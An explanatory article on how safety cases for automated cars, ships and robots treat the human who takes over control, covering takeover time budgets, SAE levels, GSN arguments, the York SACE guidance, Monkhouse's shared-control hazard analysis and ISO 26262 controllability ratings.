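# Human-machine handover in autonomous systems: how safety cases treat the human as a component

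## What are a handover and a safety case?

A handover is the transfer of control between an autonomous system and a person, in either direction. A handover from the machine to the person is a takeover. Handovers happen in cars, ships, aircraft and workplace robots because many of these machines can work alone only under certain conditions and rely on a person in others. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. When the machine relies on a person to step in, the safety case must also argue that the person will be ready, quick enough and competent.

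*Body of Knowledge definitions*, from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) at the University of York, calls a system autonomous if it makes decisions that a person might otherwise have made and that require some understanding of the situation, such as stopping at a red light. This includes systems that share decisions with people. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is automatic but not autonomous. AAIP's body of knowledge is a maintained collection of what developers must show to assure autonomous systems, with guidance on how to show it.

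### One takeover on a motorway

A car might drive itself along a motorway at 108 km/h (30 metres a second) while the driver answers e-mail. Its designers meant the driving system to work only on motorways, in fair weather and where the lane lines are clearly visible. These conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD).

The lane lines fade for a short stretch, but the car keeps driving itself because the software can bridge the gap with a digital map or by following the vehicle in front. SAE International, the engineering association from which the car industry takes much of its vocabulary, uses a similar case in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) to show that a passing change in conditions need not count as leaving the ODD. A little later the lines disappear and do not return, and roadworks begin 360 metres ahead. The car now issues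 a takeover request, perhaps a tone and a message on the screen. SAE International's term for this is "request to intervene"; the term in UN vehicle rules is "transition demand". The car keeps driving for at least several seconds to give the driver time to return their attention to the road.

ISO's technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) breaks the driver's part in a handover into events that researchers can time. The driver stops typing, looks up, finds the centre of the road, and moves a hand towards the wheel and a foot towards the pedals. The driver grips the wheel and then steers, brakes or presses a switch, and the automation gives up control. The driver also has to regain situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This is much harder to time, because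 a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not have noticed the lorry alongside.

Takeover time runs from the request until the person has resumed control. Studies differ on what counts as "resumed", so two published takeover times may not measure the same thing. Under ISO's definition, takeover time ends when the driver intervenes or switches the automation off. The driver still needs some intervention time to carry out the manoeuvre, here a lane change before the roadworks, and may steer less well than usual for a while afterwards. ISO calls this last period the control stabilisation phase.

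Against all this stands the time budget, the time between the takeover request and the point where harm follows unless somebody has acted. ISO places that point at the system limit, the place or moment the automation cannot handle safely. In the example the limit is 360 metres away at 30 metres a second, which gives a budget of 12 seconds. Suppose the driver needs 5 seconds to take over and 4 to change lanes (both figures are invented for the illustration). ISO's formula for the margin is then:

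remaining action time = time budget − (takeover time + intervention time) = 12 − (5 + 4) = 3 seconds

A slower driver might need 9 seconds to take over. That is within the 12-second time budget, but the 4-second manoeuvre brings the total to 13 seconds, so the driver runs out of road. A safety argument based only on comparing takeover time with the time budget omits the manoeuvre and the unsteady steering afterwards.

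If the driver does nothing, the car needs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is whatever it does by itself to reduce risk. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) describes one version, in which the vehicle brings itself to a controlled stop in its own path after a prolonged lack of response. This is better than continuing into the roadworks, but it leaves a stationary car in a motorway lane, so a safety case has to count the stop as a risk of its own. Regulators set rules for how long the car must wait and what it must do.

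### Other ways for control to change hands

The roadworks surprised both car and driver, but many takeovers are planned. If the route leaves the motorway at a certain exit, for example, the system can tell the driver well in advance. ISO sorts system limits by how much notice they allow. The exit is a long-term limit. Roadworks that the system cannot handle are a mid-term limit, where the driver has a definite time budget. A short-term limit, such as one caused by a sensor's range, requires the driver to take over immediately. In ISO's report, driver performance in planned takeovers is of little interest because drivers have time to prepare. A safety case can't leave it out so easily, because a driver who has fallen asleep can miss even a planned exit.

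In all of these, the machine requests the takeover, but a person can also start one without a request, and sometimes has to. ISO gives the example of a driver in a construction zone who sees that the car is following the wrong lane markings and grabs the wheel. The software issues no request because it does not recognise its own mistake, which is called a silent failure. Without a request, takeover time has no starting point. Researchers can instead measure decision time, from the moment the driver detects the failure to the decision to disengage, but this leaves out the time the failure went unseen. So evidence that people respond quickly to an alarm does little to show whether they will notice an error without one. Other takeovers that the person starts are optional, as when a driver in a traffic jam switches the automation off to leave by a faster route.

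Handing control back to the machine can also go wrong. The system signals that it is available, the driver presses a button, the automation starts and the driver lets go. There may be a delay between the button and the start, for technical reasons or by design, and a driver who lets go during the delay leaves nobody steering the car. ISO notes that the physical part of this handover ends visibly, when the driver's hands and feet have left the controls. It is harder to tell when the driver has finished the mental part, which is making sure that the automation has taken over. Some steering systems also resume by themselves once the driver stops turning the wheel, so control can pass back without a new decision by the driver.

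### What the SAE levels ask of the person

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). For handovers, the important difference between levels is the human's duty, which changes most between Levels 2 and 4.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, watching both the road and the system and responding as needed without waiting for a warning. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its ODD, and the person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who need not watch but must be receptive. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which people notice without monitoring. Receptivity covers more than takeover requests. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and act even without a request, but the user is not expected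 to notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror.

At Level 4 the system must be able to reach a stable, stopped condition without help, so safety no longer depends on the person. Designers may let somebody take over, or may block takeovers to reduce the risk of a crash. Some Level 3 cars can also stop safely by themselves in some places, such as where there is an empty hard shoulder. SAE International still counts them as Level 3 because they cannot guarantee a safe stop everywhere in their ODD. Where they can't, the safety argument depends on the person.

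Whether drivers can take their hands off the wheel is a poor guide to a system's level of automation. Mercedes-Benz has announced a motorway system that allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, but the company says drivers must always be ready to take over (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). Level 3 systems are a separate development and are still coming to some markets. Volkswagen has started testing one in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

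Drivers may mix these up. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a critical review of the SAE scheme, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) think hands-off Level 2 systems may be especially hard for users to tell from Level 3. They cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car had reached the European market. They also describe a simpler scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, with assisted, automated and autonomous modes. In automated mode, the vehicle has full responsibility until it prompts the driver to take over again. Kim and colleagues do not think a clearly better taxonomy is easy to find, and the SAE levels remain the usual ones.

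A level describes the role that the design gives the person, who may not perform it. SAE International states explicitly that a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. It is therefore a mistake for a safety case to argue that the driver will be receptive because the system is Level 3, since the level establishes only that the driver is supposed to be.

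### How a safety case sets out its argument

Engineers in many industries write safety cases, which are much older than self-driving cars. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a method from the University of York, adopts a common definition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given operating environment. This limit matters because an argument that holds for dry motorways in Germany may fail for wet ones, or for another country's drivers. The York method describes the operating conditions in an operational domain model (ODM), which serves the same purpose as the ODD, and has a separate branch of argument for what happens outside those conditions, including times when a person has control.

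A long argument in prose is hard to check, so many engineers draw it, often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. Its reference text is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which explains how smaller claims add up to a bigger one. A circle holds a "solution", which refers to evidence. Other shapes hold the context in which a claim applies and the assumptions behind it. Arrows join the shapes and may not form a loop, because a claim must not end up supporting itself.

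Here is a small invented fragment for the motorway car, written out in words:

| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Takeovers at motorway roadworks are acceptably safe. |
| Context C1 | Description of the car's ODD |
| Strategy S1 | Argument over the car's warning, the driver's response and the stop if no response comes |
| Goal G2 | The car issues a takeover request at least 12 seconds before the roadworks. |
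| Solution Sn1 (for G2) | Test-track results for the warning |
| Goal G3 | The driver takes over and completes the lane change within 12 seconds. |
| Solution Sn2 (for G3) | Results of a driving-simulator study |
| Goal G4 | The car brings itself to a controlled stop if the driver does not respond. |
| Solution Sn3 (for G4) | Test-track results for unanswered requests |

The fragment asserts that if G2, G3 and G4 are true, G1 is true. SCSC stresses that GSN only documents an argument, and that its benefit lies in helping readers understand and challenge the reasoning. For example, a driver might seize the wheel after 3 seconds without having understood the scene, and then steer into the barrier. G3 fails for that driver, and G4 does not help, because the driver did respond and so nothing triggers the car to stop. The argument does not cover a driver who responds inadequately, and this gap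 is easier to see in a nine-line fragment than it would be in a long document.

A writer could also state "The driver is alert and able to take over" as an assumption instead of a goal. GSN permits this. The statement would need evidence as a goal, but GSN defines an assumption as a statement made without substantiation. The assumption would also apply to the whole argument beneath it.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about inspection robots, held in Manchester. Six British regulatory and assurance bodies took part, including those for nuclear power, shipping and civil aviation. Participants expected the evidence in an assurance case to include guarantees that human operators can intervene when needed. A safety case is one kind of assurance case.

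The approach to G2 and G4 is fairly clear. Engineers write down a requirement, build the car to meet it and test whether it does. This matches AAIP's definition of verification as "the evaluation of compliance to a specification". The same glossary defines a component as any element that forms part of a system, which would seem to include the driver in G3. But nobody built the driver to a specification. The manufacturer did not choose or train the people who will buy the car, and someone who changed lanes well in a simulator may be tired or absorbed in an e-mail when a real request comes. Engineers can include people in their analysis by rating controllability, which is how likely the people involved are to avoid harm once a hazard has arisen, or by estimating a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task when it is needed. Either figure needs evidence, and if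 a test against a specification is not available, that evidence must come from somewhere else.

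## Where does the handover stand in the safety argument?

The invented fragment for the motorway car put a claim about the driver beside claims about the warning and the automatic stop, as though the same sort of evidence could support them all. In a full safety case, a claim about the driver can appear in several places, and where it appears affects how much anyone has to prove. SACE, the York guidance on autonomous systems, illustrates this because one of its eight stages, Stage 7, covers the edge of the ODD and what lies beyond it.

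Hawkins and colleagues first issued the guidance in July 2022, and version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly changed the verification stage. Each stage has a pattern, a GSN argument with blanks that developers fill in for their own machine. "Shall" marks requirements, while notes and examples only clarify.

### Inside the ODD and outside it

The top claim in the York pattern, G0, is that the autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it. G1 covers the system inside its defined autonomous operating context, which consists of the ODD, the machine's autonomous capabilities and the scenarios it will meet. G7 covers the system outside that context. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists rather than giving one, because it depends on ethics, law and risk perception as well as engineering.

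Human control comes under G7, which applies when a machine is outside its operating context, whether because of an unplanned excursion or because a human operator has taken control as planned. G0 covers the whole operational life, so the safety case must include what happens after the automation switches off. If a driver takes over before roadworks and hits a barrier ten seconds later, the accident counts against G7 even though the automation worked as intended.

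Three claims support G7:

- G7.1: the system is "aware when it is leaving" its ODD, which for a machine means that it detects the boundary.
- G7.2: the system carries out a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside the ODD.
- G7.3: the system remains safe during all transitions across the boundary.

### Recognising the boundary

A machine can request a takeover in good time only if it detects the edge of its ODD, and it often has to do so indirectly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose ODD sets a maximum rainfall intensity. The car has a rain sensor for its automatic wipers, so its designers treat the switch to rapid wiping as the edge of the ODD. This is acceptable because rapid wiping starts at a lower intensity than the ODD's limit. Similarly, a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a simple limit of 12 km/h. Such margins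 guard against sensor error, but they also lead to more handovers, some in conditions the machine could have handled.

Sometimes a system's operational design domain (ODD) has no clear boundary to detect. A farm robot's ODD might include rain but exclude snow. If heavy rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot has no obvious point at which to stop and request help.

Developers must examine at least four cases: the machine approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it on the way out, approaches it from outside, and crosses it on the way back in. In each case, they consider how errors in timeliness, accuracy or hysteresis could make recognition of the boundary unsafe. The machine may recognise the boundary too early or too late, and it may report a boundary that is not there or miss one that is. Hysteresis means that the machine keeps its previous result for a time, which may be too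 short or too long. Six possible errors in each of four cases give 24 combinations to check.

Several of these errors change what the driver has to do. If the motorway car detects the roadworks 4 seconds late, it has already covered 120 of the 360 metres, and the driver has 8 seconds instead of 12. A driver who needs 5 seconds to take over and 4 to change lanes is then 1 second short, instead of having 3 seconds to spare. The delay comes entirely from the sensors, but the accident would look like the result of a slow takeover. A study of takeover times is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the safety case also shows when the request comes.

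If the car fails to detect the boundary, it issues no request, and the handover depends on the driver noticing. With too little hysteresis, the car may flip between "inside" and "outside", rapidly issuing and cancelling requests. Where this is likely, Hawkins and colleagues suggest keeping the machine in the "outside" state for a minimum period. They also warn that testing alone may not give enough evidence if the boundary is complex, because tests can only sample it.

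### Four states and twelve transitions

For G7.3, developers need a model of how the machine moves between autonomous and non-autonomous operation. Hawkins and colleagues adapted theirs from a 2020 paper on automotive safety arguments by John Birch and colleagues. It has four states:

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | State 1 | State 2 |
| Operating non-autonomously | State 3 | State 4 |

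There are twelve possible moves between four states, and the guidance has a table with a short safety assessment of each. In condensed form:

| Move | What happens | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | The machine leaves the ODD and stays autonomous | Increased risk, perhaps temporary |
| 1→3, 1→4 | Autonomous operation ends, either inside the ODD or on leaving it | Should be safe if the handover succeeds in time |
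| 2→1 | The machine returns to the ODD and stays autonomous | Lower risk; should be safe |
| 2→3, 2→4 | Autonomous operation ends after a period outside the ODD | Should be safe; removes a high-risk situation |
| 3→1, 4→1 | Autonomous operation starts inside the ODD | Normal; should be safe |
| 3→2, 4→2 | Autonomous operation starts outside the ODD | Should never happen; system error |
| 3→4, 4→3 | The machine crosses the boundary under non-autonomous control | Should be safe |

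The full wording is that moves out of State 1 should be safe "if control can be handed over successfully and within appropriate time". The difficult part of a takeover is meeting that condition. A developer who copied the entry into a safety case would still need evidence that the people concerned can take control successfully and in time.

The same condition should apply to the moves from State 2 to States 3 and 4, where the table omits it. If the motorway car drives into the roadworks before the driver takes over, ending autonomous operation stops the automation from driving where it was not designed to, but it also gives the driver a harder job than before, with cones on both sides and no time budget left. The table lists starting the automation as normal, but that can also go wrong, for example when the driver lets go of the wheel too soon.

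"Operating non-autonomously" also describes the machine and leaves open whether anyone is competently in charge. When the slower driver in the motorway example takes over after 9 seconds, the car has reached State 3 and the transition is complete in the model. But the driver no longer has room to change lanes, so the car hits the roadworks under human control. "Appropriate time" therefore has to allow for the manoeuvre as well as the transfer.

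Hawkins and colleagues illustrate transitions with a ship that can navigate autonomously while the channel is wide enough to leave sufficient margins. If the width varies, autonomous navigation may engage and disengage repeatedly, handing control to the crew each time it disengages. It would be unsafe for the system to stay in control after the channel becomes too narrow (a move from State 1 to State 2), or to give up control in a wide channel, when the crew may not be in a position to take over.

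That second failure is a move from State 1 to State 3. The handover itself creates the danger, because the automation would have handled the situation. The ship may be able to avoid some of these transitions by taking a route with wider channels. A minimum period in the "outside" state could also help, because the crew would keep control through a series of narrow stretches instead of taking over at each one.

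### When the machine has left its ODD

Developers must also define a minimum risk strategy, which sets out how the machine should respond outside its ODD. Often the best response is to return to the ODD. An autonomous submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car in extreme weather cannot change the conditions and needs another response. Hawkins and colleagues compare some strategies to the safe modes of a satellite, which turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands. A minimum risk strategy may include handing control to a human operator where possible, so it is broader than a minimum risk manoeuvre, which the machine performs by itself.

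*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), an overview of the York methods that shares four authors with the SACE guidance, describes Stage 7 more narrowly than the guidance does. In the overview, the stage covers safety outside the ODD where handing control back to a person is "impracticable or unethical", which might suggest that a practicable handover needs no argument in Stage 7. The guidance includes handovers both among the transitions to assess and among the possible strategies. It also allows that if a handover fails, or nobody is available to take over, continuing autonomously outside the ODD may be the safest option left.

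The strategy must account for the risks that the people involved are willing to bear. For a car, the occupants and other road users bear the risk, but the engineers who design it judge whether that risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want developers to document and communicate the basis for that judgement. This matters for takeovers because someone else has decided that the driver will take on the task and the danger of failing at it.

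Once developers have a strategy, they must verify that the machine implements it. This verification can be enough if the strategy is to rise to a shallower depth, but if the strategy is to hand over to a driver, it shows only that the car issues its request and releases control correctly.

The pattern has the same limitation. None of the fourteen lower claims under G7 mentions a person. Evidence about drivers would fit most naturally under G7.3, which requires developers to identify unsafe transitions and minimise their risk, but the pattern cites only the transition assessment report there. That report records an analysis of the transition model, which an analyst could complete at a desk, so a developer whose machine relies on takeovers needs to add its own claims and trials.

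### Five difficulties with relying on people

Hawkins and colleagues do discuss the human side, in a note about handover as a minimum risk strategy. The note lists five difficulties, beginning with handover time, which lasts until the person can operate the system safely, including having situation awareness. Drivers have needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's lateral control after taking over. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 1,050 metres in that time, almost three times the distance to the roadworks in the motorway example. A driver can often act before the steering has settled, so 12 seconds may still be enough, but the 35-second figure suggests that the driver will be changing lanes while steering less steadily than usual.

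The next difficulty is that people are generally bad at monitoring machines. The task is dull, and they do it especially badly if they rarely have anything more engaging to do. They often miss the moment to intervene. They may also lack the information they need, and distance from the machine makes this worse.

Competency also suffers if handovers are rare, because people get little practice. The handovers that do occur tend to come in difficult or unusual situations that demand more skill than ordinary operation. Commercial pilots keep up certified skills, but Hawkins and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect this of people in many other settings. SACE covers only work done before a system goes into operation. Even good evidence of competence at launch could go out of date as users come to rely on the automation, so somebody would have to check for that later.

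The other two difficulties are dangers that a person adds. In an unsafe override, the machine is behaving safely, but the operator misunderstands what it is doing, takes control and makes the situation worse. Authority problems arise when it is unclear whether the person or the machine has control, particularly during a transfer. The two may then act against each other, or each may leave the task to the other.

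Because these points are in a note, developers can follow the guidance without answering each one separately. They must still determine how their transitions could be unsafe, and doing that honestly for a driver or a ship's crew seems to require considering all five points. The guidance leaves developers to find their own method for working out how human and machine actions combine. Helen Monkhouse, who co-wrote the paper behind the transition model with Birch, has tried to supply one.

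### Monkhouse's model of shared control

*An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) starts from an older diagram by the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, a British consortium, that shows the driver as part of the loop that controls the vehicle. Car safety engineers have assumed that a driver in this loop is always aware of the situation, and have credited the driver's ability to prevent accidents in their controllability ratings. The assumption becomes doubtful once a machine does some of the driving.

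The enhanced vehicle control model divides driving into three levels. The strategy level includes planning a route, the manoeuvring level includes following another car or negotiating a junction, and the control level consists of steering, braking and accelerating. A person, a machine or both may act at any level. Each builds a picture of the road through its own senses or sensors, compares new information with that picture, and may change its behaviour if the two do not match.

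The model is useful for handovers because it keeps these pictures separate. Suppose a car in the next lane cuts in ahead. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, may not brake until the other car is well into the lane. An attentive driver will usually see the move coming and react much earlier. Here the driver's better perception prevents trouble, but the same difference in perception could lead a driver to take control just as the machine is about to act, or to wait for the machine to act when it has detected nothing.

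The three researchers applied the model to adaptive cruise control, with and without lane centring, and to a traffic jam assistant. They took 26 groups of driving tasks from an existing list and asked who does each task, who monitors it and who can keep it safe. The traffic jam assistant affected 8 of the 26 groups.

The exercise also revealed tasks missing from the list, which other researchers had written for manual driving. Drivers now have to decide when to use the automation, monitor it and resume steering. This can be difficult when similar systems behave differently. Audi offered traffic jam assistance on both the Q2 and the Q7, but only the Q7 could follow a line of cars around a stranded vehicle. A driver who switched between them could easily misjudge what the car would do.

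Monkhouse and colleagues acknowledged that their model did not include time and had no accompanying method. Omitting time was a serious gap for takeovers, because so much depends on how many seconds each step takes.

### A method for finding the hazards

Two years later, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022), a doctoral thesis at York, presented a method and a safety case pattern. The method adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst using STPA lists the losses to avoid, draws a diagram of what controls what, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. The controller might fail to take the action, take it when it is dangerous, mistime it, or continue it for too long or too short a time. The analyst then looks for scenarios in which this could happen.

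Analysts using STPA usually put the driver at the top of the diagram, as an operator giving commands to a machine. Monkhouse instead uses the enhanced vehicle control model as the diagram, with the person and the machine together at every level. She adds questions about whether either could misunderstand an event, choose the wrong action, or choose the right one too slowly.

Monkhouse's worked example is Alfa Romeo's Highway Assist System, a Level 2 feature that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. In one scenario, a driver sees an object far down the road, feels the steering wheel move, and does nothing, assuming that the car is steering around the object. But the system is only making a small correction within the lane. In another scenario, the driver nudges the wheel by accident. The system treats this as an attempt to take over and switches itself off, so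 nobody is steering. Monkhouse turns scenarios like these into requirements. The designers should specify how hard and how long a driver must steer to cancel the system, and drivers should always be able to see whether it is on.

She also analysed the Automated Lane Keeping System, the Level 3 motorway feature in UN Regulation 157. By her count the regulation has at least 5 clauses on the driver's availability and awareness and 19 on the transition of control. Her analysis found several ways for a takeover to fail:

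- The car does not issue a request before a closed lane.
- The request comes too late for the driver to take over calmly, and the driver makes large, hurried movements.
- The driver does not act on the request, so the car stops in a live lane and another vehicle may hit it from behind.
- The car is braking when control passes to the driver, who does not continue braking or presses the accelerator by mistake.

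One resulting requirement is that the car should keep steering until it has confirmed for "x" seconds that the driver is available and the driver has acknowledged the request. Another is that the transfer should take longer when there is traffic ahead or alongside. Both are sensible, and Monkhouse writes that she had not previously thought about how traffic density affects the time drivers need. But the first requirement gives no value for x. The method can show where a safety case needs a number, but the number has to come from measurements of people.

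The safety case pattern turns the steps of the method into an argument. Its top claim is that the feature avoids accidents caused by shared control. The supporting claims are that the analysis found all the relevant unsafe actions and scenarios, that safety requirements deal with them, and that tests in those scenarios show safe behaviour. Monkhouse fills in the pattern for the lane keeping system but leaves the claim about testing undeveloped, because testing was outside her research. Most of the evidence about real drivers would have to go under that claim.

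In her evaluation, the model could represent features from Level 1 to Level 4, and most sharing of control happened at the manoeuvring level. She found it much harder to show that the method finds hazards other methods miss. She compared her results for the Alfa Romeo system with a lane centring study published by the US road safety agency, but that study covered only faulty electronics, so the two analyses differed in scope.

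Monkhouse also ran a workshop of about four hours with eight engineers from Oxbotica, a British self-driving software company. The engineers filled in the table showing who performs, monitors and ensures the safety of each task in their own Level 4 system, and their answers differed widely. Monkhouse could not tell whether the method was unreliable or the engineers had understood the exercise differently. Either explanation is troubling for a safety case, because engineers who disagree about what the person is responsible for will write different claims about that person. The engineers also noticed that the list of driving behaviours needed an entry for managing the transfer of control, and Monkhouse added one.

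### Four places for a person in the argument

Monkhouse points out that car engineers see the driver both as the problem automation should solve and as the final safeguard when automation fails. These views conflict, but a safety case can easily contain both without anybody noticing, because they appear in different branches. It helps to check, each time the case mentions a person, which of four places that person occupies in the argument.

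The least demanding way to include the handover in a safety argument is as an assumption in the context. The older view that the driver is always in the loop and aware was an assumption of this kind. GSN does not require evidence for an assumption, but the developer still needs a reason to believe it holds for the actual users and a way to find out in service if it doesn't. Assuming that the driver holds a licence may be reasonable. But if the car would crash when an assumption fails, as it might if the driver is assumed to be awake but is asleep, the statement should be a claim supported by evidence.

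A person can also be a mitigation, preventing harm after a hazard has arisen. The evidence must then show how often people succeed in the time available and in the conditions in which the hazard occurs. Those conditions may affect both the machine and the person. In Monkhouse's analysis of the lane keeping system, fog degrades the sensors' performance and leads to a takeover request, and the poor visibility also makes it harder for the driver to regain situation awareness. A success rate measured in clear weather would be too high for takeovers caused by fog.

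When the person is a source of hazard, the developer has to look for harmful actions, such as unsafe overrides and accidental steering, as well as failures to act. The evidence is a hazard analysis that covers such harmful actions, followed by trials that test whether the design prevents or tolerates them.

Finally, a safety argument can treat the human as an element with its own requirements, much like a sensor or a brake. The evidence must then show that the people who will do the job meet those requirements. A table that makes the driver responsible for a task does not show that anyone can do it. A ship's operator can select and train the crew, set their hours, run drills and keep records of all this. A car manufacturer can do little of this for drivers, so most requirements on the driver have to become requirements on the car, such as a clearer warning or a check that the driver is available.

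A driver who steers sharply around an obstacle that the car has missed is a mitigation in the safety argument, but one who makes the same movement because of a shadow on the road is a source of hazard. A high threshold for cancelling the automation reduces the risk from the mistaken reaction but also makes it harder for the driver to avoid a real obstacle. The branch of the argument that relies on the driver to intervene and the branch that guards against mistaken interventions must use the same threshold, so evidence for one may weaken the other.

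### A takeover argument written out

The version below covers a driver who responds badly, which the earlier fragment for the motorway car did not. It would go under G7.3 as part of the argument about the move from State 1 to State 3. The fragment is invented, although H3 is partly based on Monkhouse's requirement for the lane keeping system.

| Element | Text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal H1 | Takeovers before motorway roadworks are acceptably safe. | H2 to H5 |
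| Context | The car's ODD; a speed of 30 metres a second; any licensed driver, including one who has borrowed the car | |
| Strategy | Argue over the request, the transfer, the driver's manoeuvre and the car's response if that fails | |
| Goal H2 | The car detects the roadworks and issues a request at least 12 seconds before them. | Track tests and simulations, including late and missed detections |
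| Goal H3 | The car keeps control until it has confirmed that the driver is available and the driver has acknowledged the request. | Tests with unavailable drivers and accidental steering |
| **Goal H4 (weakest claim)** | A driver who has acknowledged the request understands the surrounding traffic and completes a safe lane change before the roadworks. | Driving-simulator study |
| Goal H5 | If the driver does not acknowledge the request, or acknowledges it but does not avoid the roadworks, the car stops before reaching them. | Track tests |

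H4 is the weakest claim because it is the only one engineers cannot test directly on the product they will sell. They can observe a hand on the wheel or a button press, but a driver may acknowledge a request out of habit before looking in the mirror. The simulator study covers some drivers for some hours, while the context in the table allows anyone with a licence. The claim therefore includes a tired driver who borrowed the car that morning, although the evidence probably does not cover that case.

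The developer could make H4 easier to satisfy by having the car issue the request earlier. To give the driver five more seconds, the car would have to detect the roadworks 150 metres further away or get their location from an up-to-date map. The car could also avoid the takeover by choosing another route, as the ship does when it picks a wider channel.

Relying on H5 instead, with the car stopping automatically if the driver fails, could create a hazard for a driver who was about to succeed. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second needs 90 metres to stop, so it must start braking no later than 9 seconds after the request. A driver who takes over after 7 seconds and changes lanes in 4 would clear the roadworks with a second to spare, but would be halfway through the lane change when the car began to brake. To show that this is rare enough, the developer needs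 to know how many drivers take over that late and still complete the manoeuvre, which is the same kind of evidence that H4 lacks.

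## How much credit may be taken for a person who is watching?

Goal H4 in the motorway argument had no good evidence behind it, but car makers routinely count on drivers in their safety work. They do this through controllability, one of three ratings in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A favourable rating lowers the standard's requirements for the machine. If the rating is too favourable, the car has less protection than it needs.

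### From controllability to an integrity level

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software fault. Engineers consider what each malfunction could do in a particular driving situation. They rate its severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and the exposure from E0 (so unlikely that it can be ignored) to E4 (for example, a situation that takes up more than 10% of driving time). Controllability has four classes:

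| Class | Meaning | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the strictest. The standard sets out the combinations in a table, but adding up the class numbers gives the same answer if none is zero. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough.

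Suppose a fault stops the motorway car's automatic steering in a bend at 108 km/h. People could die, so the severity is S3, and motorway driving is common enough for an exposure rating of E4. Engineers might rate controllability as C1 if the driver is watching the road with both hands on the wheel, but they have to rate it as C3 if the driver is asleep.

| | Alert driver | Nobody able to respond |
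|---|---|---|
| Ratings | S3, E4, C1 | S3, E4, C3 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |
| Integrity level | ASIL B | ASIL D |
| Target for dangerous random hardware failures | Below 1 in 10 million hours | Below 1 in 100 million hours |
| Share of the hardware failure rate that must be harmless or covered by a safeguard | At least 90% | At least 99% |

The credit taken for a watching driver affects the car's design as well as the numbers in its safety case. When the steering develops a fault, it can switch itself off and sound a warning if an alert driver is there to take over. Without one, switching off would cause an accident, so the car needs a second way to steer.

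The classes are also coarse. If the steering fails once in 10 million hours and 1 driver in 100 cannot cope, there is one uncontrolled failure in a billion hours. With no driver, every failure is uncontrolled, so even at the ASIL D limit there is one in 100 million hours, ten times as many. Engineers do not normally multiply the targets like this, but the calculation shows that losing the driver removes a hundredfold protection and the stricter target restores only a tenfold one. The gap arises because C3 covers everything from 89% of drivers coping to none.

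The evidence for a rating can be weak. Under the standard's guidance, a trial in which 20 out of 20 people succeed can support a C2 rating. With 95% confidence, that result shows only that the success rate is at least about 85%, which is below the 90% that defines C2. Showing 90% with the same confidence requires 29 people without a failure, and showing 99% requires 299. The standard states that a trial large enough for C1 may not be feasible, so a C1 rating usually depends on engineering judgement.

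Engineers applying ISO 26262 also base the rating on a driver who holds a licence, is not tired and obeys the law, with some allowance for foreseeable misuse. That assumption is doubtful for a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour.

### Ratings that outlast the driver

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls one resulting mistake the implicit controllability pitfall. A company installs its automated driving system in an ordinary car whose brakes and steering already comply with ISO 26262, and cites that compliance in its safety case. But the car maker's engineers may have given a brake fault a good controllability rating because they assumed a driver would press the pedal harder, which nobody will do if the automation is driving.

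The brakes are the same and their documentation is still accurate, but the safety argument no longer holds because every response that the original engineers expected from a driver now falls to the automation. The company may not know what those responses are, because they are recorded in the car maker's internal analyses. It needs to see those analyses and rate each hazard again without the driver. Either the automation must provide the missing response or the part must meet a higher integrity level.

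ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The function may work as designed but be inadequate for the situation, or people may misuse it in ways the designers could have foreseen. Direct misuse can set off a hazardous event, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a town centre. Indirect misuse makes a hazardous event harder to control or its consequences worse, as when a supervising driver stops watching. The definition of misuse excludes deliberate tampering.

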